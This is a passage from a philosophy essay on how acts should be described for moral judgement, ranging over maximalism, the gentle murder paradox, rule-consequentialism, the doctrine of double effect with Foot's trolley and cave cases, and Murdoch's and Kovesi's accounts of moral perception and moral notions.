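The trouble is worse when the acts are simultaneous. In another of Holly Smith's cases, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. It would be best if she neither changed lanes nor accelerated, but she is going to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt the traffic. Since she is going to change lanes, it would be better if she accelerated, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it would be better if she stayed in her lane. Together, these two judgements imply that she should accelerate and stay in her lane, which would make her hit the truck.

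Smith concluded that we should compare complete descriptions of what Jones could do at that moment, rather than judge each part of what she does while holding the other parts fixed, because she controls all the parts at once. Jones has four options: do both things, only the first, only the second, or neither. Doing neither is best.

Maximalism turns this into a general theory. A maximal option is, roughly, one so specific that no other option includes it, though Portmore allows for options that differ only in morally unimportant details. We judge maximal options directly, for example by their consequences. A less specific option is permissible if and only if some permissible option includes it. Opening the bag is permissible because opening it and eating one cookie is permissible, and that is permissible because it is part of a maximal option with the best outcome.

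Portmore argues for this by showing that three plausible claims conflict:

1. Where consequences don't conflict with any other moral consideration, an option is permissible if and only if it has the best consequences.
2. If an option is permissible, anything that one must do in order to take it is permissible.
3. An option can have the best consequences even though something one must do in order to take it does not.

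Portmore illustrates the third claim with a doctor whose patient needs an injection. A proper dose would be best, no injection would be worse, and an improper dose would kill him. The doctor hates the patient's race and is forming the intention to kill him, so if she injected him, she would give the improper dose. By the first claim, the proper dose is permissible, but injecting him is not, since injecting him would lead to his death. By the second claim, injecting him is permissible, because she can't give the proper dose without injecting him. Portmore keeps the second and third claims and restricts the first to maximal options.

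If an act is permissible under a specific description, it is also permissible under a more general one, but the reverse doesn't hold. The doctor may inject the patient, but it doesn't follow that she may inject him with an improper dose. Portmore notes that a theory on which permission passed from the general description to the specific one would be absurd, because it would permit a father who may feed his daughter to feed her broken glass.

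The same difficulty can arise for other theories. *Maximalism and the structure of acts* points out that if a Kantian holds that acts are permissible just when they conform to a universalizable maxim, a specific act may pass this test while a more general act included in it fails. Portmore thinks nearly every existing moral theory therefore needs revising.

### Objections to maximalism

Many philosophers find it obvious that Procrastinate shouldn't accept, but maximalism seems to permit him to. Portmore replies that the answer depends on whether Procrastinate could ensure that he writes by resolving this morning to do so, which the story leaves out. If he could, he should accept and make the resolution. If no resolution would work, writing isn't among his present options. He can choose only between accepting without writing, worth 0, and declining, worth 5, so he should decline.

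This seems sensible for an email he must answer today. Possibilists object that Procrastinate will be able to write when the book arrives, and that his future laziness is still his own. If nothing the murderer could resolve today would stop him from killing ten people tomorrow, Portmore's account of options again implies that he ought to kill one today. Portmore compares Procrastinate's power over his future self with Portmore's own power over how Congress will vote. This is a strange way to think about oneself, though it may describe some people accurately.

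A further objection concerns how much an option includes. In *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, Gustafsson argues that maximalism can't give the right prescriptions in some cases. In Portmore's modified version of one case, somebody offers you a game with two boxes. You can see $1,000 in the first. The second contains $1 if you already intended to take both boxes when you agreed to play, and $1,000,001 if you didn't. You learn this only after agreeing. Taking both boxes therefore gets you $1,001 if you already intended to do so when you agreed, and $1,001,001 if you formed the intention later. Either way, you perform the same voluntary acts of agreeing to play and taking both boxes. If options consist only of voluntary acts, maximalism can't tell you to do the better of the two.

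Portmore's solution is to include intentions, beliefs and desires in a person's options, provided that these attitudes respond to reasons. For the judge, giving the thief five years out of compassion and giving him five years out of dislike for the prosecutor then become different options, even if she would say and sign exactly the same things. Someone who thinks, as Ross did, that motives affect how good the agent is but not whether she acts rightly will resist such a detailed description.

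Maximalists must also exclude some descriptions that turn out to be true. In another of Portmore's cases, a golfer knows that a demon will kill everyone if he tees off and slices the ball, but give everyone a tiny reward if he tees off without slicing it. He slices about half his shots, whatever he tries to do. If "tee off without slicing" were an option, it would be his best one, and teeing off would be permissible. Portmore says it isn't an option, because the golfer can control only whether he tees off and what he tries to do. Even if he happens not to slice the ball, "he teed off without slicing" will be a true description of what he did, but it won't have been one of his options.

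According to maximalism, then, we should describe an act as specifically as the agent's control allows. But people who agree about every consequence can still disagree about what she controls, and so about how specific the description should be.

### Gentle murder

Both possibilists and maximalists rely on the inference from a specific act to a more general one. If I ought to do something, I ought to do whatever it includes. Zellner and others treated this principle, normative inheritance, as basic to reasoning about duty. James Forrester produced an awkward counterexample in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan* (1984):

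1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Smith can't murder Jones gently without murdering him.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The fourth line follows from the second and third, and the last follows from the fourth and fifth by inheritance. The last line contradicts the first, yet it seems the first three could all be true together.

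Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 1985 that the fourth line is ambiguous. Using Davidson's idea that verbs of action refer to events, he read it as a claim about the murder, that it ought to be gentle. It doesn't follow that there ought to be a murder, just as someone who says the noise next door ought to be quieter doesn't want there to be noise. This explains well what we mean when a murder is under way. It is less clear what the line refers to beforehand, when Smith can still refrain and there may never be a murder. Lou Goble argued in 1991 that this reading doesn't resolve every version of the paradox, and he gave up inheritance instead.

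Jackson and Pargetter had already rejected inheritance because of Procrastinate. But we use the principle constantly. If a doctor ought to give a proper dose, a nurse will infer that the doctor ought to give an injection. If we drop the principle, we must explain why this inference is safe and Forrester's isn't. Jackson later accepted some inferences of this kind for acts done at the same time. According to Portmore, Jackson now agrees that a man who ought to raise both arms ought to raise his left arm.

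Others object to the step from the second and third lines to the fourth. On their view, the second line states a conditional duty, which ranks the gentle ways of murdering Jones above the others. Adding that Smith will murder Jones doesn't make this duty unconditional, because Smith could still leave him alone. Possibilists say the same about Procrastinate's conditional duty to decline. This objection also fits maximalism, since every option that includes the murder is impermissible as long as Smith has one that doesn't.

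This repair seems the most natural, because it keeps both the everyday inference and the advice to be gentle. It also explains what changes once Smith can no longer refrain. If he has given Jones a poison with no antidote, and can now only decide whether to relieve the pain, he unconditionally ought to relieve it. But we would then describe his duty as relieving Jones's pain, not as "murdering him gently", because the second description includes something he can no longer decide.

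### Rules that mention everything

A consequentialist can try to avoid the problem of options by judging rules rather than single acts. On this view, an act is right if it accords with the rules that would have the best consequences. But rules also describe acts, and David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that if we describe acts fully enough, theories that ask "What if everyone did the same?" collapse into act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences.

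Suppose a hundred people work beside a lawn. Crossing it saves each of them a little time, worth 1. The lawn survives up to twenty crossings a day, but a twenty-first kills it, which is a loss of 500, and later crossings do no further harm. The total is 100 − 500 = −400 if everyone crosses and 0 if nobody does, so "never cross" is a better rule than "always cross".

Suppose that only five other people will cross today. One more crossing does no damage and gains 1, so the rule would do better with an exception for days when fewer than twenty others cross. If thirty others will cross, the lawn will be ruined anyway, so an exception for days when more than twenty do also gains 1. With both exceptions, the rule becomes "cross unless exactly twenty others do", which requires the same of each person as act-utilitarianism does. Lyons argues that we can repeat this procedure with any rule. Whenever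 breaking the rule would do more good, some feature of the situation explains why, and we can write that feature into the rule. Once the rule includes every feature that affects the outcome, the two theories require the same acts.

It is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that rules automatically restrain act-utilitarianism. But agreement about each act doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. If all one hundred people cross, each can correctly say that ninety-nine others did, so nobody has broken the refined rule, and the total is still −400. If twenty cross and eighty stay off, nobody has broken it either, and the total is 20. Donald Regan examined cases with this structure in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). A simpler rule that assigns each person one day in five to cross would produce the better result every day.

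Later rule-consequentialists replied to Lyons by defining the right code as the one that would do the most good if the vast majority of people accepted it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the view. Accepting a rule involves more than complying with it. People have to learn it, remember it and apply it when they are tired or tempted, and other people come to rely on it. A rule with hundreds of exceptions would be hard to teach, and people would find exceptions in their own favour. The best code must therefore consist of fairly coarse rules, such as "keep your promises", with a few exceptions that most people can recognise. Such a code won't always agree with act-utilitarianism.

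This reply succeeds against Lyons, and it gives a reason for choosing one level of description over another that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what matters. The code leaves out rare details such as Tom's birthday because nobody would gain by teaching them. However, the code will sometimes forbid an act that plainly does more good. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called obeying in such a case rule-worship. A defender can answer that people who break rules whenever they feel sure of doing more good are often wrong, but this doesn't address the cases where they are right.

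How coarse the rules should be also depends on who has to learn them. Judges have legal training, give written reasons and can be overruled on appeal, so a code for judges could contain more exceptions than a code for everyone. It might allow leniency out of compassion if judges felt compassion for the right people, and forbid it if they mostly felt it for people like themselves. We would need to study courts to find out which is the case. Even if the best code included "give like sentences for like offences", which is short enough to teach, judges would still have to decide which offences are alike.

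## Does the agent's intention fix the description?

A consequentialist assesses what an act brings about, whatever the agent intended, while an older tradition starts from the intention. On the older view, we could choose among the true descriptions of an act by keeping those that mention what the agent was trying to do.

### Natural kinds and moral kinds

In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas distinguishes the natural kind of an act from its moral kind. Killing a man is a single natural kind, but Aquinas counts it as an act of virtue when done to uphold justice and an act of vice when done to satisfy anger. For him, an act gets its moral kind from its end, which is what the agent wills in doing it. An act may have several remote ends, each serving the next, but only one proximate end, which determines its kind.

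In a later question, *The good and evil of human acts, in general*, Aquinas judges an act by its object as well as its purpose, so a good purpose is not enough to make an act good. The object is roughly what the act does, and to what or whom. Taking what belongs to someone else is bad because of its object, even if the thief gives the money to the poor. Sex between spouses and adultery are the same natural kind of act, and either can produce a child, but only the first has an object that accords with reason. An act must also be right in its circumstances and purpose, and a single defect is enough to spoil it, so giving to the poor out of vanity is not good without qualification either. Aquinas still gives the purpose some priority, repeating Aristotle's remark that a man who steals in order to commit adultery is more an adulterer than a thief.

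Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, a defence of their own theory of action, argue against taking the "object" of an act to be whatever an onlooker would see. They present Aquinas as correcting two twelfth-century theologians. Readers took Peter Abelard to hold that only intentions are good or bad, and Peter Lombard answered that some acts are wrong whatever the agent wills. Aquinas agreed that some acts are always wrong, but he thought their wrongness lay in the will too. If someone forges a document to raise money for the poor, his further purpose is good, but his choice to forge it is wrong.

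The judge who gave the thief five years meant to pass a lawful sentence and to spare him a longer time in prison, so "applied the law" and "spared him" both describe what she intended. "Treated him more lightly than others" describes what she intended only if she wanted to favour him over them.

### One act with two effects

Aquinas uses the same idea to defend killing in self-defence. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he says that one act may both save the defender's life and kill the attacker. If the defender intends only to save himself, his act is lawful, provided that he uses no more force than he needs. A private person may not aim at the attacker's death, but a soldier or an officer of the court may do so for the public good, though even he sins if he acts from private hatred.

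Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect, which holds that we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, which has four conditions. Suppose a pregnant woman has cancer of the womb, and a surgeon removes the womb knowing that the foetus will die.

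1. The act in itself must be good or at least indifferent. Removing a diseased organ is good.
2. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The surgeon intends to cure the woman, not to kill the foetus.
3. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. Removing the womb cures the woman, and the death of the foetus does nothing to help.
4. There must be a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect. Here the woman would otherwise die.

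Under the fourth condition, a doctor can't excuse a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying that he intended only to stop the pain. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, mentions merchants who knowingly sold poisonous oil for cooking. They didn't intend the deaths, but she regards them as murderers, just like some gravediggers who handed out the oil to get more work. Many defenders of the doctrine also require the agent to minimize the harm. Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risks to spare civilians.

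We can't use the doctrine of double effect alone to decide how to describe an act, because its first condition already requires a description. We have to decide whether the surgeon's "act in itself" was removing a womb or removing a womb with a living foetus inside. To apply the second and third conditions, we then have to say which effects belong to her plan.

Foot explains why the doctrine attracts people who don't share its religious background. A mob will kill five hostages unless a magistrate frames an innocent man and has him executed. The driver of a runaway tram can steer away from five men on one track towards one man on another. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the magistrate must not frame anyone. According to the doctrine, this is because the magistrate needs the innocent man to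 die, whereas the driver doesn't need anyone to die. If the man on the track saved himself by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would have no reason to kill him, but if the hanging failed, the magistrate would have to kill the innocent man some other way.

### The man in the mouth of the cave

In another of Foot's examples, a fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is inside the cave and he will drown with the others. In the other, his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him. The explorers might argue that they intend only to blast him out of the way and merely foresee that this will kill him.

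Foot thinks believers in double effect would rightly reject this but would struggle to say why. They would have to explain how close a harm must be to what we aim at to count as part of our aim. This is known as the closeness problem.

Even if blasting the man out and killing him are a single event, the explorers could intend to remove him without intending to kill him, because an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. So the claim that there is only one event, which resembles a suggestion Foot makes about another case, doesn't show that they intend the killing. Foot adds that even if there were two events, they would be much too close together for the doctrine to separate them. This is surely right about the cave, but it doesn't explain what closeness is.

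The philosopher Henry Sidgwick defined intention to include whatever we know will result from our actions. On his definition, the surgeon who removes the womb also intends the death of the foetus, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes anything. Finnis and colleagues cite an American judgment about General Eisenhower, who sent soldiers onto the beaches of Normandy knowing that many would die. It would be strange to say that he intended to kill them.

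Finnis and colleagues give a counterexample to the view that a harm is intended if it is inseparable from what the agent does. A woman with an uncontrollable stutter testifies at her brother's trial. She can't speak without stuttering, but she doesn't intend to stutter and is doing her best not to.

A third test, drawn from Foot's crowbar example, is whether the agent would have to try again if the harm didn't occur. It gives the right answers about the magistrate and the driver. But if the fat man flew out of the cave and landed unhurt, the explorers would be delighted, so on this test they don't intend his death. In his Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett took the point further with the case of a terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Bennett argued that, strictly speaking, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war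 is over. If they then came back to life, his plan would still have succeeded.

In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) writes that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if agents intend as means only what is strictly necessary for their ends, under the descriptions that make it necessary.

### Crushing a skull to save the mother

The same problem arises in a medical case that Catholic moralists have debated since the nineteenth century. In some births the baby's head was too large to pass, and the mother would die unless the doctor crushed the baby's skull so that he could remove the body, an operation called a craniotomy. The traditional answer was that he must not operate, because he would directly kill the child by crushing the skull, whereas if he refused, he would foresee the mother's death without intending it.

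The Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued several responses on such operations between 1884 and 1902. *Magisterial teaching on vital conflicts* argues that we need to read them in their historical context, and notes that for about forty years the Church has in practice tolerated disagreement about craniotomy among faithful Catholic scholars.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to the traditional answer on its own terms. The doctor needs only to make the baby's head smaller, so the death isn't a means to saving the mother and should count as a side effect, like the death of the foetus in the cancer case. The second and third conditions then seem to be met, and the mother's life is a serious reason. This leaves the first condition, and whether the act meets it depends on whether we call it "crushing a baby's skull" or "reducing the size of its head".

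Foot admits that Hart's reading fits the way people had stated the doctrine. She rejects it because the explorers could then use the same defence, which would make nonsense of the doctrine. But the comparison with the cancer case can also count against the surgeon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers find it hard to see why the death isn't a side effect in both operations, while others find it hard to see why it isn't part of the means in both.

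### Only the agent's plan counts

Finnis and colleagues accept the conclusion that Hart offered as an objection. On their theory, a person deliberating compares proposals, each to pursue some end by some means. When he adopts one, his act is whatever that proposal includes. Any other result is a side effect, however certain or immediate.

They illustrate this with a farmer who castrates his calves to make them fatter and calmer. This also makes them sterile, which is of no use to him and is sometimes a nuisance. Anyone watching would say that he is sterilizing the calves, but on their theory he isn't, because the calves' sterility is neither his end nor his means. Even a welcome effect can be unintended. If a company closes its factory in January rather than May to stop the workers forming a union, and also makes a little money from the timing, it doesn't intend the gain unless the directors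 acted partly for the money.

The morally relevant description of the craniotomy is then something like "changing the size of the baby's head so that it can pass", which doesn't include killing the baby.

Finnis and colleagues treat a person's proposal as a fact about his reasons, so he can't change it by feeling sorry or choosing gentler words. They imagine a spy whose guest has discovered his treason. He pushes her off a cliff with great regret and then checks that she is dead. He planned to silence her by killing her, so he intended her death. People are also responsible for side effects. If a hospital doctor lets a patient die because he has gone out to complete a profitable deal, he is guilty of manslaughter, and his sin may be graver than that of a shopkeeper who kills the mobster extorting money from her.

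But the theory does seem to admit the explorers' excuse. They propose to clear the mouth of the cave, and the man's death does not help them do it. Someone who accepts the theory can still object that blowing him up is unfair to him, especially if his head is outside and he would have lived. But he loses the protection of an absolute rule against intentional killing. Foot also mentions killing a healthy person for "spare parts" to save several patients. The surgeon needs the organs, and would presumably be glad if the donor could survive without them. If the surgeon doesn't intend to kill, the rule no longer covers one of the clearest cases it was meant to forbid.

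The judge's sentence doesn't raise this difficulty. If she gave the thief five years out of compassion, knowing that others had got seven or eight, then on this theory treating him more leniently than them was a side effect. But the other thieves are complaining that she was unfair, and people can be unfair in the side effects they accept. How close a harm is to someone's plan matters most to those who think there are things we may never intend.

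### Intention is not a speech to oneself

Anscombe thought the distinction between what we intend and what we merely foresee was essential to Christian ethics, but she objected to the way other Catholics used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on her quotes her description of a devout bomber who "directs" his intention so that any innocent blood he sheds counts as accidental. She knew a boy who was puzzled when his schoolmaster told him it was an accident that people were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki when the bombs fell.

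Anscombe blamed this on a picture of the mind derived from Descartes, in which an intention is an inner event a person can produce by telling himself what he means to do. On her view, what a man intends depends on what he does and what he does it to achieve, in circumstances he knows about. Whatever the bomber is thinking, he is killing people to make their government surrender. This doesn't make every foreseen death intentional. A doctor may give a dying patient a drug for pain, knowing that it will shorten the patient's life, without murdering him.

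She later ridiculed the kind of excuse the explorers offer, comparing it to claiming that one is merely moving a knife through a region of space that a human neck plainly occupies. On her view, therefore, "blew the man to pieces" and "crushed the baby's skull" describe what the agents intentionally did, as do "cleared the opening" and "saved the mother".

This seems a better account of the cave, but it doesn't settle which of the plain facts an agent's intention must include. The stuttering witness knows that she will stutter. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades plainly puts his own body where the grenade will explode. If that is enough to make him destroy himself intentionally, his heroism is hard to distinguish from suicide. Anscombe would need to explain why the neck belongs in the description of what the man with the knife intends, while the stuttering merely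 accompanies the testimony.

Anscombe's view is also severe about craniotomy. If the doctor intentionally kills the baby by crushing its skull, an absolute prohibition requires him to let the mother die instead, even when the baby will die with her. Cremaschi argues that such prohibitions are incompatible with Anscombe's theory of action. He recommends keeping the theory but replacing the prohibitions with the older distinction between perfect duties, which are strict, and imperfect duties, which leave some latitude. The doctor would then have to admit that he crushed the baby's skull, but could still argue that doing so was right.

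### Involving the victim

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to do without closeness by asking whether the agent intended to affect the victim in a way that in fact harms him, not whether the agent intended the harm. He calls it direct agency when someone deliberately involves a person in something because the involvement serves a purpose, and this involvement harms them. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing of this kind for the victim or intends something that doesn't contribute to the harm.

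For Quinn, it doesn't matter whether the explorers intended the man to die, because they intended to blow him out of the cave, and this killed him. The doctor who performs a craniotomy intends to crush the baby's skull, the terror bomber intends to bomb civilians, and the surgeon who wants spare parts intends to cut out the donor's organs. The tram driver, by contrast, intends nothing for the man on the track, and his plan would work just as well if the track were empty. The surgeon who removes a cancerous womb doesn't need to do anything to the foetus either. Quinn thus keeps the traditional contrast between this operation and the craniotomy without deciding whether either death was intended.

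Quinn holds that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency but not always wrong. He could therefore permit a craniotomy when both mother and child would otherwise die, which seems an advantage of his view.

His account has more trouble with acts that the doctrine was supposed to allow. The soldier on the grenade deliberately uses his own body as a shield, which is direct agency. Shelly Kagan remarks that if someone else had shoved him onto the grenade to save the others, we would certainly say that person intended the harm. Killing an attacker with overwhelming force seems to be direct agency too. We can justify both acts in other ways, since the soldier volunteers and the attacker is to blame for the danger. But then the difference between direct and indirect agency doesn't explain why self-defence is permissible, even though self-defence was the case Aquinas began with.

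Quinn objects to direct agency because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. This describes what the magistrate does to the innocent man well, but it fits the cave less well, because the explorers have no use for the fat man and would have been better off without him. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects instead that people can do some apparently permissible acts for the very reasons Quinn finds offensive, so his rationale would condemn acts that the doctrine is meant to permit. Others think the distinction is worth keeping but needs a better rationale, and *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) tries to supply a secular one.

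### Descriptions that nobody may drop

In *Human Acts* (1963), Eric D'Arcy argued that there are limits to how we may describe an act. The accordion effect allows us to stretch "crushed the baby's skull" into "saved the mother". But D'Arcy held that some kinds of act are so significant that, except in special contexts, we may not replace the word for the act with a word for its consequences if the new word conceals what kind of act it was.

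"The magistrate prevented a massacre", "the explorers cleared the exit" and "the doctor saved the mother" may all be true, but by D'Arcy's principle none of them is acceptable alone, because each leaves out a killing. The principle applies whether or not the death was part of anyone's plan, so the closeness problem doesn't arise. It also applies to the tram driver, who killed a man even if he was right to steer, so it requires us to mention the killing but doesn't settle whether it was wrong.

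D'Arcy's principle covers only one direction of the accordion effect. It forbids replacing the description of a significant act with a description of its consequences, but Truman's defenders, who said that he merely signed an order, replaced a killing with an earlier step. Ruling that out would require a companion rule. The principle also depends on a list of significant kinds of act. Killing obviously belongs on the list, but the judge's critics and defenders disagree about whether "gave one thief less than the others" does, and the principle can't settle that disagreement.

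Bennett attacked the distinction on which the principle relies. In "Whatever the Consequences" (1966), he considered someone who forbids craniotomy because they believe it is always wrong to kill the innocent. On this view, the doctor who operates kills the baby, while the mother's death is only a consequence of his not operating. Bennett asked why only the baby's death counts as part of what the doctor does. We tend to count a result as part of what someone did if it was certain to follow, followed quickly, and didn't depend on anyone else's decision. But the mother's death may also meet all these conditions.

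Bennett found one remaining difference. Almost anything the doctor might do with his hands would leave the mother to die, whereas only a few precise movements would kill the baby. He saw no reason why this should matter morally in itself. The number of other movements that would have led to the same death is certainly an odd basis for an absolute prohibition.

If we draw the line between act and consequence by moral significance, as D'Arcy does, and not by certainty or speed, we can't use that line to support a moral verdict. For example, if we insist on the word "killed" because we already think that killing matters, we can't then argue that killing matters because it is part of the act and not a consequence.

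Bennett's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to derive a prohibition from the way we separate acts from consequences. It doesn't show that killing is no worse than letting die, because killing may be worse for other reasons. Foot, who had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, came to prefer the explanation that our duty not to injure people is generally stricter than our duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The magistrate would have to injure one man to help five others. Similarly, Foot thinks there is something wrong with us for letting people starve in distant countries, but that it would be nonsense to treat this as no different from sending them poisoned food.

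Foot still gives intention some role. She imagines someone who decides not to feed a beggar because medical researchers need bodies. He only lets the beggar die, but she thinks we are inclined to see this as a breach of the duty not to injure, and that his aiming at the death seems relevant. Bennett could still ask why the duty not to injure is the stricter one, and Foot relies more on examples than on argument to show that it is.

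Bennett could accept D'Arcy's principle as a rule about honest reporting. A doctor who says only that he saved the mother leaves out a fact that his listeners would need in order to disagree with him, rightly or wrongly.

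## Can experienced judgement, or a court's rules, settle the level?

D'Arcy's principle and Kant's test both work only if somebody has already noticed what matters about an act. Some philosophers think no formula can select the right description, so we have to depend on people who have learned to notice what matters.

### The mother-in-law who looks again

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch gives the best-known example in *The Idea of Perfection*, a 1964 essay in The Yale Review. A mother, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and sometimes rude. M, who is very correct, never lets this show. In time she tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as "refreshingly simple" rather than vulgar, and as spontaneous rather than undignified.

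Murdoch adds that D may by now have emigrated or died, so the change can't be due to anything new that D does. M also behaves as well before the change as after it. Murdoch thinks M has done something worthwhile, but a philosopher who assesses only what people choose to do will find nothing here to assess. In *Iris Murdoch*, Gomes quotes her earlier claim, from a 1956 paper, that moral differences are "differences of vision not of choice".

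M is describing a person, but much of what she redescribes is behaviour. She first thought a remark D made at dinner was pert, and later thought it was frank. Two judges might differ in the same way over one file if one sees a frightened boy and the other sees a practised thief. Each would have made most of the decision before considering what sentence to give because, as Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see".

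This seems true of many moral disagreements, but not all. The judge who gave the thief five years and a critic who would have given him seven may both see him as a frightened boy and still disagree about whether his fear should shorten his sentence when other thieves, perhaps just as frightened, got eight years.

Murdoch thinks M makes progress by using words such as "vulgar" and "spontaneous", which express thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* contrasts this with Hare's analysis, in which a word like "rude" combines a neutral description with an evaluation that the speaker adds. If Hare is right, M had the facts about D from the start and changed only her evaluation of them. According to Bergqvist, in *Moral Perception*, Philippa Foot held that we should understand thin terms, such as "good", through thick ones, rather than the reverse.

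It is hard to say in neutral words what all rude remarks have in common. A person who didn't see why anyone would mind them could memorise a list, but he wouldn't know whether to add a new remark to it. Hare's followers can answer that M applies "vulgar" and then "simple" to the same accent and the same clothes, so there must be something neutral that both words describe. This is a fair point, but M has also changed her mind about which other things D's manner is like. "Vulgar" groups D's accent with showing off, while "simple" groups it with plain speaking.

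### What a word is for

In *Moral Notions*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Julius Kovesi (2004) gives an account of how words group things in this way, beginning with tables. A table can have three legs or four and be made of wood or iron. We can't tell from any list of such features what counts as a table unless we also know that people want a flat surface at a convenient height for someone sitting down. Kovesi calls the features that can vary the material elements of a notion, and the reason for grouping them its formal element.

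Murder has the same structure. A murderer may use a knife or poison, or push his victim off a cliff, and each act counts as murder because he intentionally takes an innocent person's life for his own gain or satisfaction. He can defend himself by proving that he didn't intend to kill, but not by proving that his method was new. The step from "he put arsenic in the tea" to "he murdered her" is therefore no more mysterious than the step from "it has four legs and a flat top" to "it is a table". Moral notions differ from others because we form them for a different purpose, such as blaming or excusing people.

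Kovesi calls a notion complete if we formed it entirely from the moral point of view. "Killing" is incomplete because it covers both right and wrong acts, so we have to add which we mean. "Murder" covers only wrong ones, so when we say murder is wrong, we are just reminding ourselves why we have the word.

Lying is a more awkward case, because the lie that saves someone from a would-be murderer seems right. Kovesi invents the word "savingdeceit" for saving a life by deception. Dressing the victim as an old woman or pushing a wardrobe in front of his door would also count. If we had this word, he thinks, we would no longer call what we told the murderer a lie, or feel torn between two principles. He compares it to the word "threat". Without that word, we would have to say that some promises, such as a promise to hit someone on the head, ought not to be kept. Because we have it, we don't think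 of a threat as a promise.

Kovesi suggests finding the right notion for a puzzling act by asking what else would be an instance of the same thing. Suppose a critic calls the judge's five-year sentence favouritism. A teacher who raises a favourite pupil's mark and a manager who promotes his nephew are clear instances of favouritism. If the judge was moved by something about this thief that she would have ignored in anyone else, her sentence is the same kind of act. If she was moved because he was seriously ill, it is more like a doctor's decision to spend longer with her sickest patient, which nobody calls favouritism.

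This is a helpful way to think about the judge, but inventing words is risky. Foot's magistrate could call the hanging of an innocent man "savingsacrifice" and announce that savingsacrifice is right. Murdoch saw this danger and remarked that a "smart set of concepts" can corrupt people very efficiently. Kovesi guards against it by claiming that we form moral notions from the point of view of anyone, not of a particular person or group. The magistrate's word would then need a purpose that the man on the gallows could share. That is a real restriction, though it comes close to Hare's test of imagining the roles reversed. It also leaves open which shareable purposes are moral, and *Kovesi's Moral Point of View* notes that Kovesi refused to explain this in any of his writings.

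### Perception without a code

John McDowell, a philosopher whom Murdoch influenced, developed the idea of moral vision in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He holds that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires of her. According to Gomes, McDowell thinks virtue simply is this sensitivity.

McDowell argues that nobody can write down what a kind person knows. Suppose we collect her past decisions and find a rule that fits them all. Sooner or later, there will be a case where following the rule mechanically would strike her, and us, as plainly unkind. She will make an exception, and we will see that she is right. So the rule was at best a summary of her knowledge. McDowell adds that when she sees what to do, considerations on the other side may not count as reasons for her at all. A good judge who is offered a bribe, for example, doesn't see the money as a reason to take it,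 so she has nothing to weigh against her duty.

Every rule so far has needed exceptions, but this doesn't prove that no rule could be complete. McDowell also relies on Wittgenstein's observation that even the instruction "add two" doesn't determine how it should be applied. A pupil could follow it correctly up to 1,000 and then continue 1,004, 1,008, believing that he was going on in the same way. This shows that we need judgement to use any rule, even a good one, but it isn't a reason to do without rules.

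The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy went further in *Moral Reasons* (1993), arguing that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and have no force, or the opposite force, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason to return it to you, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to take it to the library. This contradicts Ross, who held that a promise or a debt always counts, even when something else outweighs it. In the judge's court, a thief's youth usually counts towards a shorter sentence, but it might count towards a longer one if he used his innocent face to get into old people's houses.

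Dancy's opponents reply that he has described the reason too briefly. The full reason for returning the book is that I borrowed it from someone entitled to have it back, and this is never true if the lender stole it. On their view, a feature seems to count for an act in one case and against it in another only because we have not described it fully. Dancy answers that the lender's entitlement is a background condition that allows my having borrowed the book to be a reason for returning it, and is not itself part of that reason.

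Looking at more cases seems unlikely to settle this, because both sides agree about what I should do with the book. They disagree about whether the relevant description is a long one that always has the same force, or a short one whose force depends on the circumstances. On either view, I need to find out who owns the book. Dancy's examples do show that we can't list short descriptions, such as "he was young" and "he had borrowed it", and use the list to tell which way each will count.

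The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) separates whether principles make moral judgements true from whether they help us think. A follower of Dancy can therefore deny that any principle holds without exception and still teach his children to return what they borrow.

### Starting from clear cases

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin suggested a practical way for a trainee judge to learn to see what matters. In the 1970s, both worked with an American commission on the ethics of research on human beings. They noticed that its members often agreed about particular experiments but gave quite different reasons. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they defended casuistry, a method that Catholic moralists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries used to resolve difficult cases.

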